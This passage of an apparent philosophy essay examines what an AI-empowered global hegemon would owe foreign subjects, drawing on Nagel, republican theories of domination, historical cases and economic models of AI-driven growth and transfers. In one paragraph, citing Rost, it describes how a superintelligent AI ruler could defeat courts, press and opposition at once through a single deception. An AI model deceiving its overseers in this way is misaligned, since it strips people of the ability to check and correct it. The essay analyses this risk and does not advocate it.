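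This duty would begin all at once. Chris Bertram called that silly in his comment on Harry's post, but a couple's duties to each other also change on the day they marry. The odder implication is that the farmer's daily life might not change that day, if the hegemon had already been controlling it by threats.

The hegemon's citizens might reply that they live under a separate code with its own taxes and courts. That wouldn't help much, because the same legislature would have written both codes and would have to justify keeping them apart. They would have a better reply if the world law covered very little. A law that only banned private weapons laboratories would apply to the farmer and require her to obey it, but it would affect her life about as much as an airport's rules affect a passenger changing planes.

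### Client governments

The hegemon might find it easier to rule through other countries' governments than to write a legal code for the whole world. It could choose the farmer's president, train his police, and remove him if he raised taxes on its mining companies. The president would still sign the laws and tell the farmer that he governed in the nation's name.

In *The Domination of States*, Gädeke (2016) imagines a small country ruled by a brutal dictator and dominated by a far more powerful neighbor. Young guerrillas overthrow the dictator and set out to build a free state, but they can carry out their plans only as long as the neighbor approves or doesn't care. In Gädeke's view, the people still lack the power to make the state fully their own, just as they did before the revolution.

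Nagel could accept this and still say that only the president claims authority over the farmer. But if a landlord hires a manager to collect the rent, the tenants are still the landlord's tenants. Whether the president is merely the hegemon's manager depends on whether he can change laws and stay in power. If he can halve the farmer's taxes and double those of the mining companies, he rules in his own right, even with a dangerous neighbor. If the hegemon would replace him within a week for doing so, it has effectively written the tax law.

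South Africa's apartheid government used client governments to get rid of people's claims on it. Between 1976 and 1981 it declared four of its "homelands" for black people independent, each with its own president and flag, and stripped millions of people of South African citizenship. Many of them kept working in South African mines and factories. When soldiers overthrew the president of one homeland, Bophuthatswana, in February 1988, the South African army restored him the same day. No other country recognized these states, and hardly anyone today thinks white South Africans stopped owing equality to the people who lived in them.

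However, these people had been part of South African society before the government tried to expel them, while the farmer has never belonged to the hegemon's society. The case is good evidence that a ruler can't end a duty of equality by installing clients, but weaker evidence that ruling through clients creates such a duty. Whether it does probably depends on how much the hegemon controls. If the hegemon dictates only foreign policy and mining law, it has to justify those. If the president signs whatever the hegemon sends him, the farmer is in almost the same position as she would be under the world code.

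### Injustice as a stage

Nagel ends his paper with the thought that unjust and illegitimate global power may have to come before global justice, which might make even an unjust hegemon seem worth having. His reason, quoted in Ella's student blog post *Nagel's Theory of an Illegitimate Global Power Regime*, is that unjust regimes "create the centralized power that can then be contested."

Much of European history fits this. Kings built strong states to win wars and collect taxes, not to treat people fairly. Smith (2013), in *A Leap into Darkness*, a dissertation on legitimacy in international politics, notes that feudal power in England essentially ended once Henry VII could ban the nobles' private armies. Parliament later limited the crown, which would have achieved much less if dozens of barons had still ruled from their own castles. Nagel expects global institutions to develop in the same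 order. They would first have to become effective, in a form the most powerful states could tolerate, and people could then demand that they be fair.

Even if a hegemon eventually led to just global institutions, that would not justify creating one. Since Nagel thinks nobody has a duty to found a world state, he can't say that a conqueror is fulfilling one. It is also doubtful that illegitimate power has to come before just institutions. The thirteen American states ratified a common constitution between 1787 and 1790, and European governments created a common court and parliament by treaty. Nagel could reply that these governments already existed and that many had violent origins, but the governments that might agree on global institutions already exist too.

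Ella has other doubts. The American colonists fought to leave the British Empire, not to make it govern better, and rebels against a global power might likewise split the world back into separate states. The colonists also won with help from France, Spain and the Netherlands, but rebels against a global regime that served all the rich countries would have no rich ally. A reader of her post suggests the French Revolution as a better comparison, because the revolutionaries took over the state they lived under. They did this without a foreign ally, partly because the king depended on the people he ruled.

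### Why rulers gave way

Some rulers have needed things that their subjects could withhold. Louis XVI summoned the Estates General in 1789 because he was nearly bankrupt and couldn't get new taxes accepted without it. That July, soldiers of his own guard regiment joined the attack on the Bastille. Charles I of England recalled Parliament in 1640, after ruling without it for eleven years, because he needed money to fight the Scots. The railway workers of French West Africa won concessions by refusing to run the trains.

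A hegemon with machines for workers, soldiers and police might need nothing from the farmer. If she and everyone she knew went on strike, its factories would keep running. If they refused to pay taxes, it could seize the money or do without it. So AI could give the hegemon the centralized power Nagel describes while removing the dependence on subjects that made earlier rulers answerable to them.

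Governments that live on oil revenue are the closest existing comparison. The political scientist Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), studied 113 countries and found that oil exports were associated with less democratic government. One explanation is that rulers who don't need to tax people don't need to bargain with them. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the finding in 2011, using data from a much longer period. But an oil state still needs soldiers who will obey, so a hegemon that used machines instead could be more independent of its subjects than any oil state has been.

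The hegemon's subjects might also find it harder to know what it was doing. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, concludes that if a superintelligent AI governed people in some limited area, safeguards that normally work separately would start to fail together, because they all rely on people's ability to oversee the ruler. A court, a newspaper and an opposition party can each catch a dishonest minister. If all three needed the hegemon's AI to understand what the hegemon was doing, one deception could fool them all. The hegemon's leaders would be human, so their motives would be easier to understand than a superintelligent AI's, but people would still have trouble checking how those leaders used their AI systems.

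Pressure could also come from the hegemon's own citizens. In 1833 more than a million people in Britain signed petitions against slavery, and Parliament abolished it in most of the empire. A large revolt in Jamaica also contributed, by showing how hard slavery would be to maintain. The law gave slave owners £20 million in compensation and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. The farmer might likewise benefit from foreign voters' consciences, but those voters would decide how much she got. And if their government no longer needed their labor or taxes either, it could ignore them too.

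There is little reason to hope that a hegemon like this one would become accountable just because past rulers often did within a few centuries of gaining power.

### One state as everyone's judge

Another view is that the hegemon's first duty to the world is to end its rule, and that sharing its wealth comes second. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant preferred separate states, even at some risk of war, to a universal monarchy in which one power had absorbed the others. He expected laws to lose their force as the territory under them grew, leading to a soulless despotism that would finally collapse into anarchy. Rawls agreed, predicting that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire with frequent civil wars. Abizadeh replies that this prediction relies on an old-fashioned view of sovereignty as centralized and indivisible, whereas a world federation could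 divide power among several levels.

Kant predicted that a world state would become a despotism and then collapse into anarchy. AI would make the collapse less likely but the despotism worse. A government in 1795 had trouble controlling distant provinces because orders traveled slowly and officials did as they liked. A hegemon that could watch every province might never lose control, so its despotism could last indefinitely.

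Kant's theory also supports an argument that doesn't depend on predictions. In *A Kantian conception of global justice*, Varden argues that the world would need a common authority even if every state acted on just principles, because general principles don't settle particular disputes, and anyone who settles them alone subjects everyone else to his own choice. If two neighbors disagree about a boundary and the stronger one builds a fence where he honestly thinks it should go, he has still acted as judge in his own case.

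In Varden's view, this is why people may force one another to live under a state. But people who have set up a state have done nothing wrong, so nobody may take it from them by force. An authority over states therefore has to develop through voluntary agreement. A hegemon that conquered the world to give it perfectly just laws would wrong the peoples whose states it replaced.

Mráz objects to Nagel that separate states, like individuals without a government, lack a common judge. This objection applies here too. Varden replies that rightful states already exist, whereas individuals without a government have nothing comparable to lose. Her reply works well for a functioning democracy but less well for a dictatorship that gives nobody any rights, because its subjects would lose much less if the hegemon abolished their state.

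### The generous ruler

In philosophy, republicanism is the view that people are free only if nobody dominates them. Smith illustrates it with a community of field workers who sleep in a fortified building. The only door locks every evening, and a man upstairs can open it by pressing a button. Every day he conscientiously lets everyone out. In another version, he makes them exercise first because it is good for them. Smith thinks the man dominates them in both versions, since only his own will makes him open the door. They are much freer in a version where they can vote to replace him.

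A generous hegemon is in the same position as the man upstairs. It might give the farmer 80 units a year, enough to raise her income to that of its own citizens, and never threaten her, but she would still have to hope that its next government felt the same way. Pettit makes the same point about a benevolent colonial government, which treats people well only because it happens to want to. He suggests that free people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, and can blame bad luck instead of a hostile will when a law goes against them. The representatives of free peoples should also be able to speak frankly to one another, which would be difficult for an ambassador whose country depended on the hegemon's payments.

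Frank Lovett, in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), counts power as arbitrary to the extent that no effective, publicly known rules constrain it. On this view, the hegemon could reduce its domination by binding itself to such rules, even without giving foreigners a vote. But only its own courts could enforce them. Courts do restrain powerful governments, but only as long as those governments obey them.

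One could object that the farmer's neighbors could also overpower her if enough of them joined together, and that this possibility alone doesn't wrong her. Republicans can answer that the neighbors would first have to organize and the police would probably stop them, while the hegemon is already organized and nobody could stop it. This difference is only one of degree, but it is very large. If the hegemon could safely give up or share its control and chooses not to, it seems to wrong the farmer, however much it pays her. If giving up control would expose everyone to something worse, keeping it is less clearly wrong.

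The hegemon might also defend its power by pointing to the tyrants it had removed. Pettit thinks only states that represent their people have a claim against outside domination. According to Gädeke, Pettit wrote that it "would be madness" to protect oppressive states in the same way. Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni would let outsiders infringe a state's freedom from domination in exceptional cases, if this reduced domination overall.

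Gädeke disagrees because a power that can decide by itself whether controlling a country would do more good than harm already dominates that country, whatever it decides. Domination is also a lasting relationship, so a hegemon can't use it to solve one problem and then stop. Gädeke doesn't rule out intervention under institutions that protect every people from domination. A hegemon could therefore help stop a massacre under such institutions, but doing so, even repeatedly, wouldn't entitle it to permanent control.

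### Leaving and sharing

Like a colonial power, the hegemon can owe the farmer both a fair share and an end to its rule. But a ruler can owe people an end to its rule without owing them any of its wealth. In August 1968, the Soviet Union and several allies invaded Czechoslovakia to stop its political reforms, and more obedient leaders soon replaced the reformers. The Soviet Union owed it to the Czechoslovaks to withdraw its troops and let them govern themselves. Czechoslovaks were somewhat richer than Soviet citizens on average, so if control through a client government had created a duty of equality between the two peoples, the Czechoslovaks would have owed the Soviets money, which is very hard to believe.

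Someone as poor as the farmer has more to gain from a shared political society. If Nagel is right that equality is owed only within such a society, the hegemon would also owe her much less if it left, so her people might prefer it to stay. In December 1974, three of the four Comoro Islands voted almost unanimously for independence from France, but nearly two-thirds of voters on the fourth, Mayotte, voted against it. Mayotte became a full French department in 2011 and is much richer than the independent islands, although its minimum wage in 2025 was still about a quarter lower than mainland France's. The United Nations General Assembly condemned the French presence there, but it is hard to say the voters were mistaken.

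Their choice meant something because France was prepared to leave. The farmer's people could make a similar choice only if the hegemon would leave when they asked, without ruining them for asking. Until they have the power to end its rule, their acceptance of a share of its wealth means little, and in that sense the power comes first. But the hegemon has no reason to delay the payments.

Leaving would also be harder for an AI hegemon than it was for France, because it could recall its machines and send them back the next day. To end its domination, it would have to either place its systems under joint control or let other countries acquire the means to resist it. Both options would mean giving up something of great economic value, and so sharing some of its wealth, because AI that can guard a border can probably also run a factory.

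Suppose the hegemon can either pay the farmer 40 units a year or transfer AI systems that would let her country produce an extra 25 units per person. She would have 60 units with the payment and 45 with the systems, but she might reasonably choose the systems because the hegemon could stop the payment whenever it liked. If every country had such systems, war might become more likely. Joint control could reduce that danger, but the hegemon's citizens would have to accept that foreigners could outvote them.

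### The advantage of claiming nothing

If claiming authority creates a duty of equality, a hegemon can save money by not claiming authority. Suppose a ruler must spend 8 units a year per subject to make subjects' shares fair, but only if it claims authority over them. Claiming authority also saves money on policing, because people who think they ought to obey need less of it. The figures below compare a past ruler with one that has AI.

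| Ruler | Policing | Fair shares | Total cost per subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past ruler, claims authority | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Past ruler, uses force alone | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| AI hegemon, claims authority | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| AI hegemon, uses force alone | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The past ruler is better off claiming authority, even if it meets every obligation that claim creates. The AI hegemon is better off by 7 units per subject if it makes no such claim and only tells people what will happen if they disobey. So even if every ruler until now has claimed a right to obedience, as Nagel's defenders say, an AI hegemon might not.

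The incentive to avoid the duty affects governments that want to respect their obligations but have as few as possible, since a hegemon that cared nothing for justice could simply ignore the duty. Many governments fit this description. After 2001, the United States held prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, which it controls completely under a lease that leaves ultimate sovereignty with Cuba. The government argued that because of Cuba's sovereignty, foreigners held there had no constitutional right to challenge their detention in American courts. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the Supreme Court rejected this argument and looked at who actually controlled the base.

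Avoiding the duties of marriage by never marrying isn't perverse, because the person stays out of the relationship. The hegemon, however, would still control the people to whom it denied standing. Interpreting claimed authority very broadly, as Nagel does for colonies, doesn't solve this problem. Abizadeh points out that if requiring a claim of authority adds anything to coercion, some possible ruler could coerce people without making that claim, and would then escape the demands of justice.

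### Repairing the theory

One repair is to follow the Supreme Court's approach and judge rulers by their conduct. If the hegemon issues standing rules, settles disputes and punishes people as offenders, it counts as claiming authority, whatever its officials say. This test would cover nearly every government in history. It might not cover a hegemon that made disobedience impossible, as the designers of Lazar's Pre-Emptopolis do, because such a hegemon would never need to convict anyone.

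Another way to repair Nagel's view uses Abizadeh's distinction between what must exist before justice applies and what justice requires people to create. Abizadeh applies it to fair cooperation, but it could also apply to claimed authority. Anyone who controls most of a population's life would then have a duty either to rule in its name, on terms it could accept, or to give up that control. A hegemon that ruled by force alone would commit a further injustice rather than escape the demands of justice. Nagel could still hold that being the supposed author of the law matters, but he would have to give up the claim that people not treated as its authors have no complaint about their shares.

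Nagel could also drop the requirement that a state claim authority and adopt Blake's theory, so that a hegemon would gain nothing by disclaiming authority. But he would then lose his main reason for denying equality to the foreigners whom guards turn back at the border. Julius's account avoids any sharp cutoff, so a hegemon would gain little by slightly adjusting its conduct to escape obligations.

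A less drastic change would keep Nagel's condition but prevent rulers from benefiting from it. A squatter who refuses to sign a lease has to leave the house and owes at least the rent a tenant would have paid for the time he spent there. Similarly, a hegemon that ruled by force alone would have to end its rule, and for every year it stayed, it would owe at least as much as a ruler who claimed authority. It would owe the 8 units in the table whether or not it claimed authority, so it would gain nothing by disclaiming it.

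This repair removes the incentive, but it is harder to set fair compensation for ruling people by force than for living in their house, which has a market rent. The farmer might compare her 20 units with what she would have had in an independent country, which could be 60 if the hegemon had never banned AI there, or with an equal share under a just world government. The hegemon would prefer the first comparison because it would owe her less, but it could hardly insist on that comparison while denying her people independence.

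## What equality would cost the hegemon

In the comparison of past and AI rulers, fair shares had an assumed cost of 8 units a year per subject. The real cost would depend on what the hegemon owed and how rich it was, and could be as little as a tenth of a percent of its output or more than 90 percent.

### Three duties in dollars

Suppose the hegemon has 320 million citizens, or 4 percent of a world population of 8 billion. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) uses International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts to put world output in 2026 at about $128 trillion. The April projection in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) was $126 trillion.

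In the first case below, the hegemon produces 25 percent of today's world output, roughly the American share. In the second, output is ten times as large and the hegemon produces 70 percent of it, the share in Davidson's illustration for Forethought. Both cases count output as income and leave out any effect of payments on how much anyone produces.

| | Today's output, 25% share | Ten times today's output, 70% share |
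| --- | --- | --- |
| Hegemon's output | $32 trillion | $896 trillion |
| Income per citizen of the hegemon | $100,000 | $2.8 million |
| Average income elsewhere | $12,500 | $50,000 |
| Cost of $1,100 a year for the poorest 800 million | 2.8% of hegemon's output | 0.1% |
| Cost of $10,000 a year for the poorest 4 billion | 125% | 4.5% |
| Cost of equal shares for everyone | 84% | 94% |

The hegemon's citizens have 8 times as much as other people in the first case and 56 times as much in the second.

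The smallest payment would fund a humanitarian floor. According to World Bank figures that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite, one person in ten lives on the equivalent of less than $3 a day, or about $1,100 a year. The table overstates the cost of raising them to $3 a day, because nearly all of them already have some income and a dollar usually buys more in a poor country. A decent life surely costs more than that, but the richer hegemon could still easily afford a more generous floor.

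The $10,000 payment represents a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. The amount is only an example, since Gabriel and Kasirzadeh don't set one. A hegemon of today's size couldn't pay it even by giving away everything it produced. The richer hegemon could, and its citizens would still have an average of about $2.7 million each.

Sharing some benefits means giving up much less than sharing money does. In 1959, Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let other carmakers use the design without paying royalties. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates that the belt has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. Volvo lost some possible income but could still put the belts in its own cars. A hegemon could publish a medical model or the design of a planting robot on the same terms, though a farmer would still need money to buy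 the robot.

Giving everyone an equal share, $160,000, would take 94 percent of the richer hegemon's output. That percentage depends only on the hegemon's shares of output and population, so it would be the same if the world were a hundred times richer. Growth can make the two smaller payments almost painless, but equality would still take the same percentage from a hegemon that keeps its lead.

The 70 percent share may never come about. *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) models a future in which the share of income going to capital grows ten times as fast as it has recently. In that future, the United States still produces only 25.3 percent of world output in 2100, and China 16.9 percent. Equality would then cost Americans about 84 percent of their output, as in the first case.

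### Incentives and the difference principle

Barry and Valentini point out that a global egalitarian may care about equal opportunities or political rights rather than equal incomes. The difference principle allows whatever inequality most benefits the worst-off, so what it requires of the hegemon depends on how taxes affect output.

Suppose each percentage point of tax reduces the hegemon's output by 1 percent of its original level. A 94 percent tax would then eliminate 94 percent of the output to be shared. A 50 percent tax would halve output and take half of what remained, raising a quarter of the original $896 trillion. Rates of 40 and 60 percent would each raise slightly less, 24 percent. The figures below show the best tax rate for people abroad under three assumptions, treating everyone abroad as having the average income.

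| Output lost per point of tax | Best tax for people abroad | Income per citizen of the hegemon | Income per person abroad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94% | $160,000 | $160,000 |
| 0.2% | 94% | $139,000 | $139,000 |
| 1% | 50% | $700,000 | $79,000 |

If output is very sensitive to tax, the difference principle lets the hegemon's citizens keep almost nine times as much as everyone else. If it is only slightly sensitive, the principle requires equality even though the world becomes poorer on average.

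The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that this argument excuses the rich too easily. If surgeons could work just as hard for less pay but refuse to, their high pay is necessary only because they refuse, so they can't justify it to their patients by calling it necessary. Citizens of the hegemon would be in the same position if they threatened to produce less when taxed for the farmer's benefit.

AI would in any case weaken the excuse that people need unequal rewards to motivate them to work. Taxing a model's owner more doesn't make the model work less, and if machines did nearly all the work, the hegemon would have to persuade very few people to do any.

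Someone still has to pay for new machines, however. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, gives a simple formula for growth in a fully automated economy:

g = sq − d

In a scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, 56 percent of output goes into new machines (s), each dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents of output a year (q), and 10 percent of machines wear out each year (d). The economy therefore grows by sq − d, or 18 percent a year.

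That leaves 44 percent of output for consumption. If the hegemon took the 4.5 percent needed for the $10,000 payments from consumption, its growth wouldn't slow. If it cut investment instead, growth would fall to a little under 16 percent. Equal shares would cost more than twice as much as its citizens consume, so growth would depend on whether the recipients reinvested as much as the old owners had. The hegemon might avoid this problem by giving people abroad shares in the machines and requiring the companies to keep reinvesting.

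The hegemon might also argue that the worst-off would gain if it paid them later, since at 18 percent annual growth a dollar invested today would be worth more than five dollars in ten years. But it could make the same argument in ten years, and the farmer might die before it paid anything. Rawls denied that one generation has to make unlimited sacrifices for richer people who come later, and repeated delay would require that of the farmer's generation.

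### Could growth abroad replace transfers?

Voters in the hegemon might prefer to help other countries grow, since that sounds less like charity and could end the need for payments. But this help would have to counteract the effects of the AI boom, which the IMF thinks is already widening economic divides, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026).

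Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) estimates how much poor countries would lose by adopting AI late. Rafael Latham-Proença, who wrote the study and its technical note, makes grants to speed up growth in poor countries at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. He begins with the Industrial Revolution. Its technology eventually reached Mali, but income per person there has gone from about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 to about a twenty-fifth today.

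His model treats an economy as a long list of tasks. Machines do a fraction f of them and people do the rest, which gives total output as

Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1 − f))^(1 − f)

where K is the stock of machines and L is the amount of labor. The tasks are complements, so a shortage of workers for the human tasks holds back the whole economy however many machines it has. As AI raises f toward 1, that bottleneck disappears and growth accelerates. In the central scenario, growth in the leading economies rises from 2 percent a year to 18 percent over 15 years.

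Poor countries follow the same path 10 years later, mainly because automation pays off later where wages are low and machines are expensive to run. Latham-Proença imagines a robot that costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker. In Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, the employer saves $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker costs $2,000 and the employer would lose $48,000. The delay in years is

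D = h × log₂(R)

where h is the number of years it takes for machine costs to halve, and R measures how much less favorable the ratio of machine costs to labor costs is in the poorer country. If costs halve every three years and the ratio is ten times worse, the delay is about ten years. For comparison, the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found that the internet, personal computers and cellphones reached slow-adopting countries about 6 to 8 years after fast ones. Poor countries then used new technologies less intensively, which is why Latham-Proença adds a few years.

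Once both economies have completed the takeoff, a delay of D years will have divided the poor country's income by e^(BD), where B is the extra annual growth from AI. If B is 16 percentage points and D is 10 years, the factor is almost 5. The study covers 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, whose average income is now $4,200. On its central settings, their average income after 25 years would be about $22,000 with the delay and about $108,000 without it. Coefficient Giving values each year of faster adoption at $42.6 trillion in present-value income, which is roughly what the $10,000 payments would cost for one year.

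So growth could fulfill much of a humanitarian duty. An average of $22,000 is well above any plausible floor, although millions of people could still gain nothing. Growth would do much less for equality. If everyone outside the hegemon followed the delayed path, the 8-to-1 gap in the first case would widen to about 35 to 1 over the 25 years, even as everyone got richer.

These results depend heavily on full automation. If AI took over only half of the tasks that people now do, growth would reach 7.7 percent instead of 18, and the delay would make poor countries' incomes lower by a factor of about 1.8. Many economists expect far less. The study cites an IMF scenario in which widespread adoption of AI raises output in sub-Saharan Africa by a total of about 4 percent over ten years.

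Latham-Proença also leaves out trade, migration, capital flows and the ownership of AI, any of which could narrow or widen the gap. And his model stops after 25 years. After that, the gap might stay at its new size, close if the AI boost faded or poor countries grew faster than the leaders, or keep widening if growth kept accelerating.

The most important simplification for a hegemon is treating the delay, D, as fixed. A state that controlled the supply of chips and enforced patents everywhere could set D at 5 years or 30. It could then hardly claim that slow growth abroad was a misfortune and that its help was generous.

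### Windfalls, shares and a UN fund

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Because nobody expects to earn such profits soon, the promise costs little to make. In one illustrative schedule, a company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent on profits between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything higher.

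Under this schedule, a company today would start paying once its profits reached about $128 billion a year, which is close to what the most profitable companies earned in 2025. In the tenfold economy, a company whose profits equaled 20 percent of world output would owe about $87 trillion a year. That would cover the $10,000 payments twice over but is about a tenth of the $845 trillion that equal shares would require.

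The clause was still a proposal in December 2026, and no law required companies to adopt it. OpenAI's history suggests one reason not to rely on voluntary promises. In 2019 it capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and said anything beyond the cap would go to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap in its October 2025 restructuring, which left the nonprofit with about 26 percent of the company. That stake might prove very valuable, but it isn't what OpenAI originally promised. A hegemon could also tax or seize a company's profits before the clause took effect.

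The Windfall Trust, a later idea of the same kind, would pay everyone alive. It addresses who should receive the money, which the original clause left fairly open, but somebody would still have to fund it.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Nick Bostrom suggests instead that private companies develop advanced AI under government regulation and let people and governments worldwide buy their shares. Foreigners would then gain from AI as owners and have some influence over the companies, and investors would still have a reason to fund them. In late 2026 this was a working paper and no government had adopted it as policy, though many people abroad could already buy shares in companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet.

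Shares go to people who can afford them. Suppose the farmer invests 1 of her 20 units, a citizen of the hegemon invests 10 of his 100, and the shares rise fiftyfold. Her shares are then worth 50 units and his 500. She is much better off, but the gap between them is much wider. The plan could do more if a public fund bought or received shares on behalf of poor people. If AI companies paid out a quarter of the richer hegemon's output in dividends, an 18 percent stake would bring in the $40 trillion a year needed for the $10,000 payments. But even if people abroad owned every share, they would receive only $224 trillion a year, about a quarter of what equal incomes would require.

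The proposed United Nations fund for AI is far smaller. A UN advisory body recommended it in 2024, and in February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion for computing power, data and training in developing countries. It was still a proposal in 2026. Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026) reported that in July Guterres told the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance that billions of people still needed access to the technology. Later that month, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026), he warned in Shanghai that AI could widen global inequality unless countries cooperated.

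As a cash payment, $3 billion would give the poorest 4 billion people 75 cents each. The fund makes more sense as a way to shorten the delay in adopting AI. If a year of faster adoption is worth $42.6 trillion, the fund would pay for itself by bringing adoption forward by less than an hour. The time is that short mostly because Latham-Proença assumes such a large takeoff, and nobody knows how much delay $3 billion could remove. But even if the takeoff were a thousandth as valuable, the fund would only have to bring adoption forward by about a month.

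### National self-determination

The British political philosopher David Miller objects to global equality even where it would be affordable. He thinks nations should be free to make their own choices and should live with many of the results. In one of his examples, two countries, Affluenza and Ecologia, start with the same resources per person. Affluenza uses them up quickly while Ecologia conserves them, so Ecologia is later much better off. Like Rawls, he objects to making the thriftier country compensate the other.

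But the farmer's country never had an equal start. In Latham-Proença's model, a country adopts AI late because of things like high interest rates, tariffs, unreliable electricity and low wages. We might reasonably hold a government responsible for its tariffs, but not for its country being poor when AI arrived.

The formula for the delay can be used to separate the effect of bad policy from other causes. Suppose the cost ratio in the farmer's country is ten times worse than the hegemon's, and bad policy accounts for a factor of 2. If machine costs halve every three years, the delay is 10 years, 3 of them due to bad policy. Without those 3 years, the eventual loss of income would fall from a factor of about 5 to about 3. So even if everyone in the country shared responsibility for its policies, including children born after parliament adopted them, their choices wouldn't explain most of the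 loss.

Miller thinks poor countries do have some claims. He accepts a global minimum of basic rights and fair terms of cooperation between countries, and Barry and Valentini note that he also seems to favor some limit on inequalities of power between societies. A hegemon that banned AI abroad or appointed other countries' presidents would destroy the self-determination he wants to protect, so it couldn't use his argument to justify keeping its money.

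Miller's objection is strongest against transfers that are repeated every year regardless of how countries use them. It would have much less force against a single large transfer of machines, or of shares in them, that gave every country a comparable start. If one country then consumed everything its machines produced and another reinvested half, Miller could say that neither owed the other anything for the resulting gap. Someone who rejected his view would still have to worry about the people in the first country who had voted to invest but were outvoted.

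### Have the builders earned it?

The other objection is that the returns from AI belong to the people who built it. They took risks and worked hard, and some had original ideas. Treating their earnings as a windfall would be unfair.

This supports a large reward, but it doesn't show that the reward should be everything AI produces. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had captured only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations since 1948. The rest went mainly to consumers, through lower prices and better products. Few people think those consumers robbed the innovators, though one could say the innovators deserved more. An inventor's claim under patent law is also temporary. A patent usually lasts about 20 years, after which anyone may use the invention.

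The builders' own contribution also becomes harder to identify as AI improves. A thousand engineers might design a system that designs its successor, and machines might build the factories for the one after that. The engineers would have started the process, but they wouldn't obviously own everything it produced, just as a man who plants an orchard doesn't obviously own every tree that grows from its seeds, particularly if those trees cover land that other people could have used.

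Even if the builders deserved every dollar, most of the hegemon's 320 million citizens didn't build the AI. The table's second case gives each of them $2.8 million a year by dividing the country's output equally. A nurse there would get that much only if the government taxed the builders or gave everyone shares. If the builders may refuse to pay the farmer because they earned the money, they may refuse to pay the nurse for the same reason. A libertarian could accept that, and would oppose both payments. But a citizen who wants the government to share AI's returns at home but not abroad can't argue that the builders earned the money. He needs an argument like Nagel's or Blake's to explain why the nurse has a claim that the farmer lacks.
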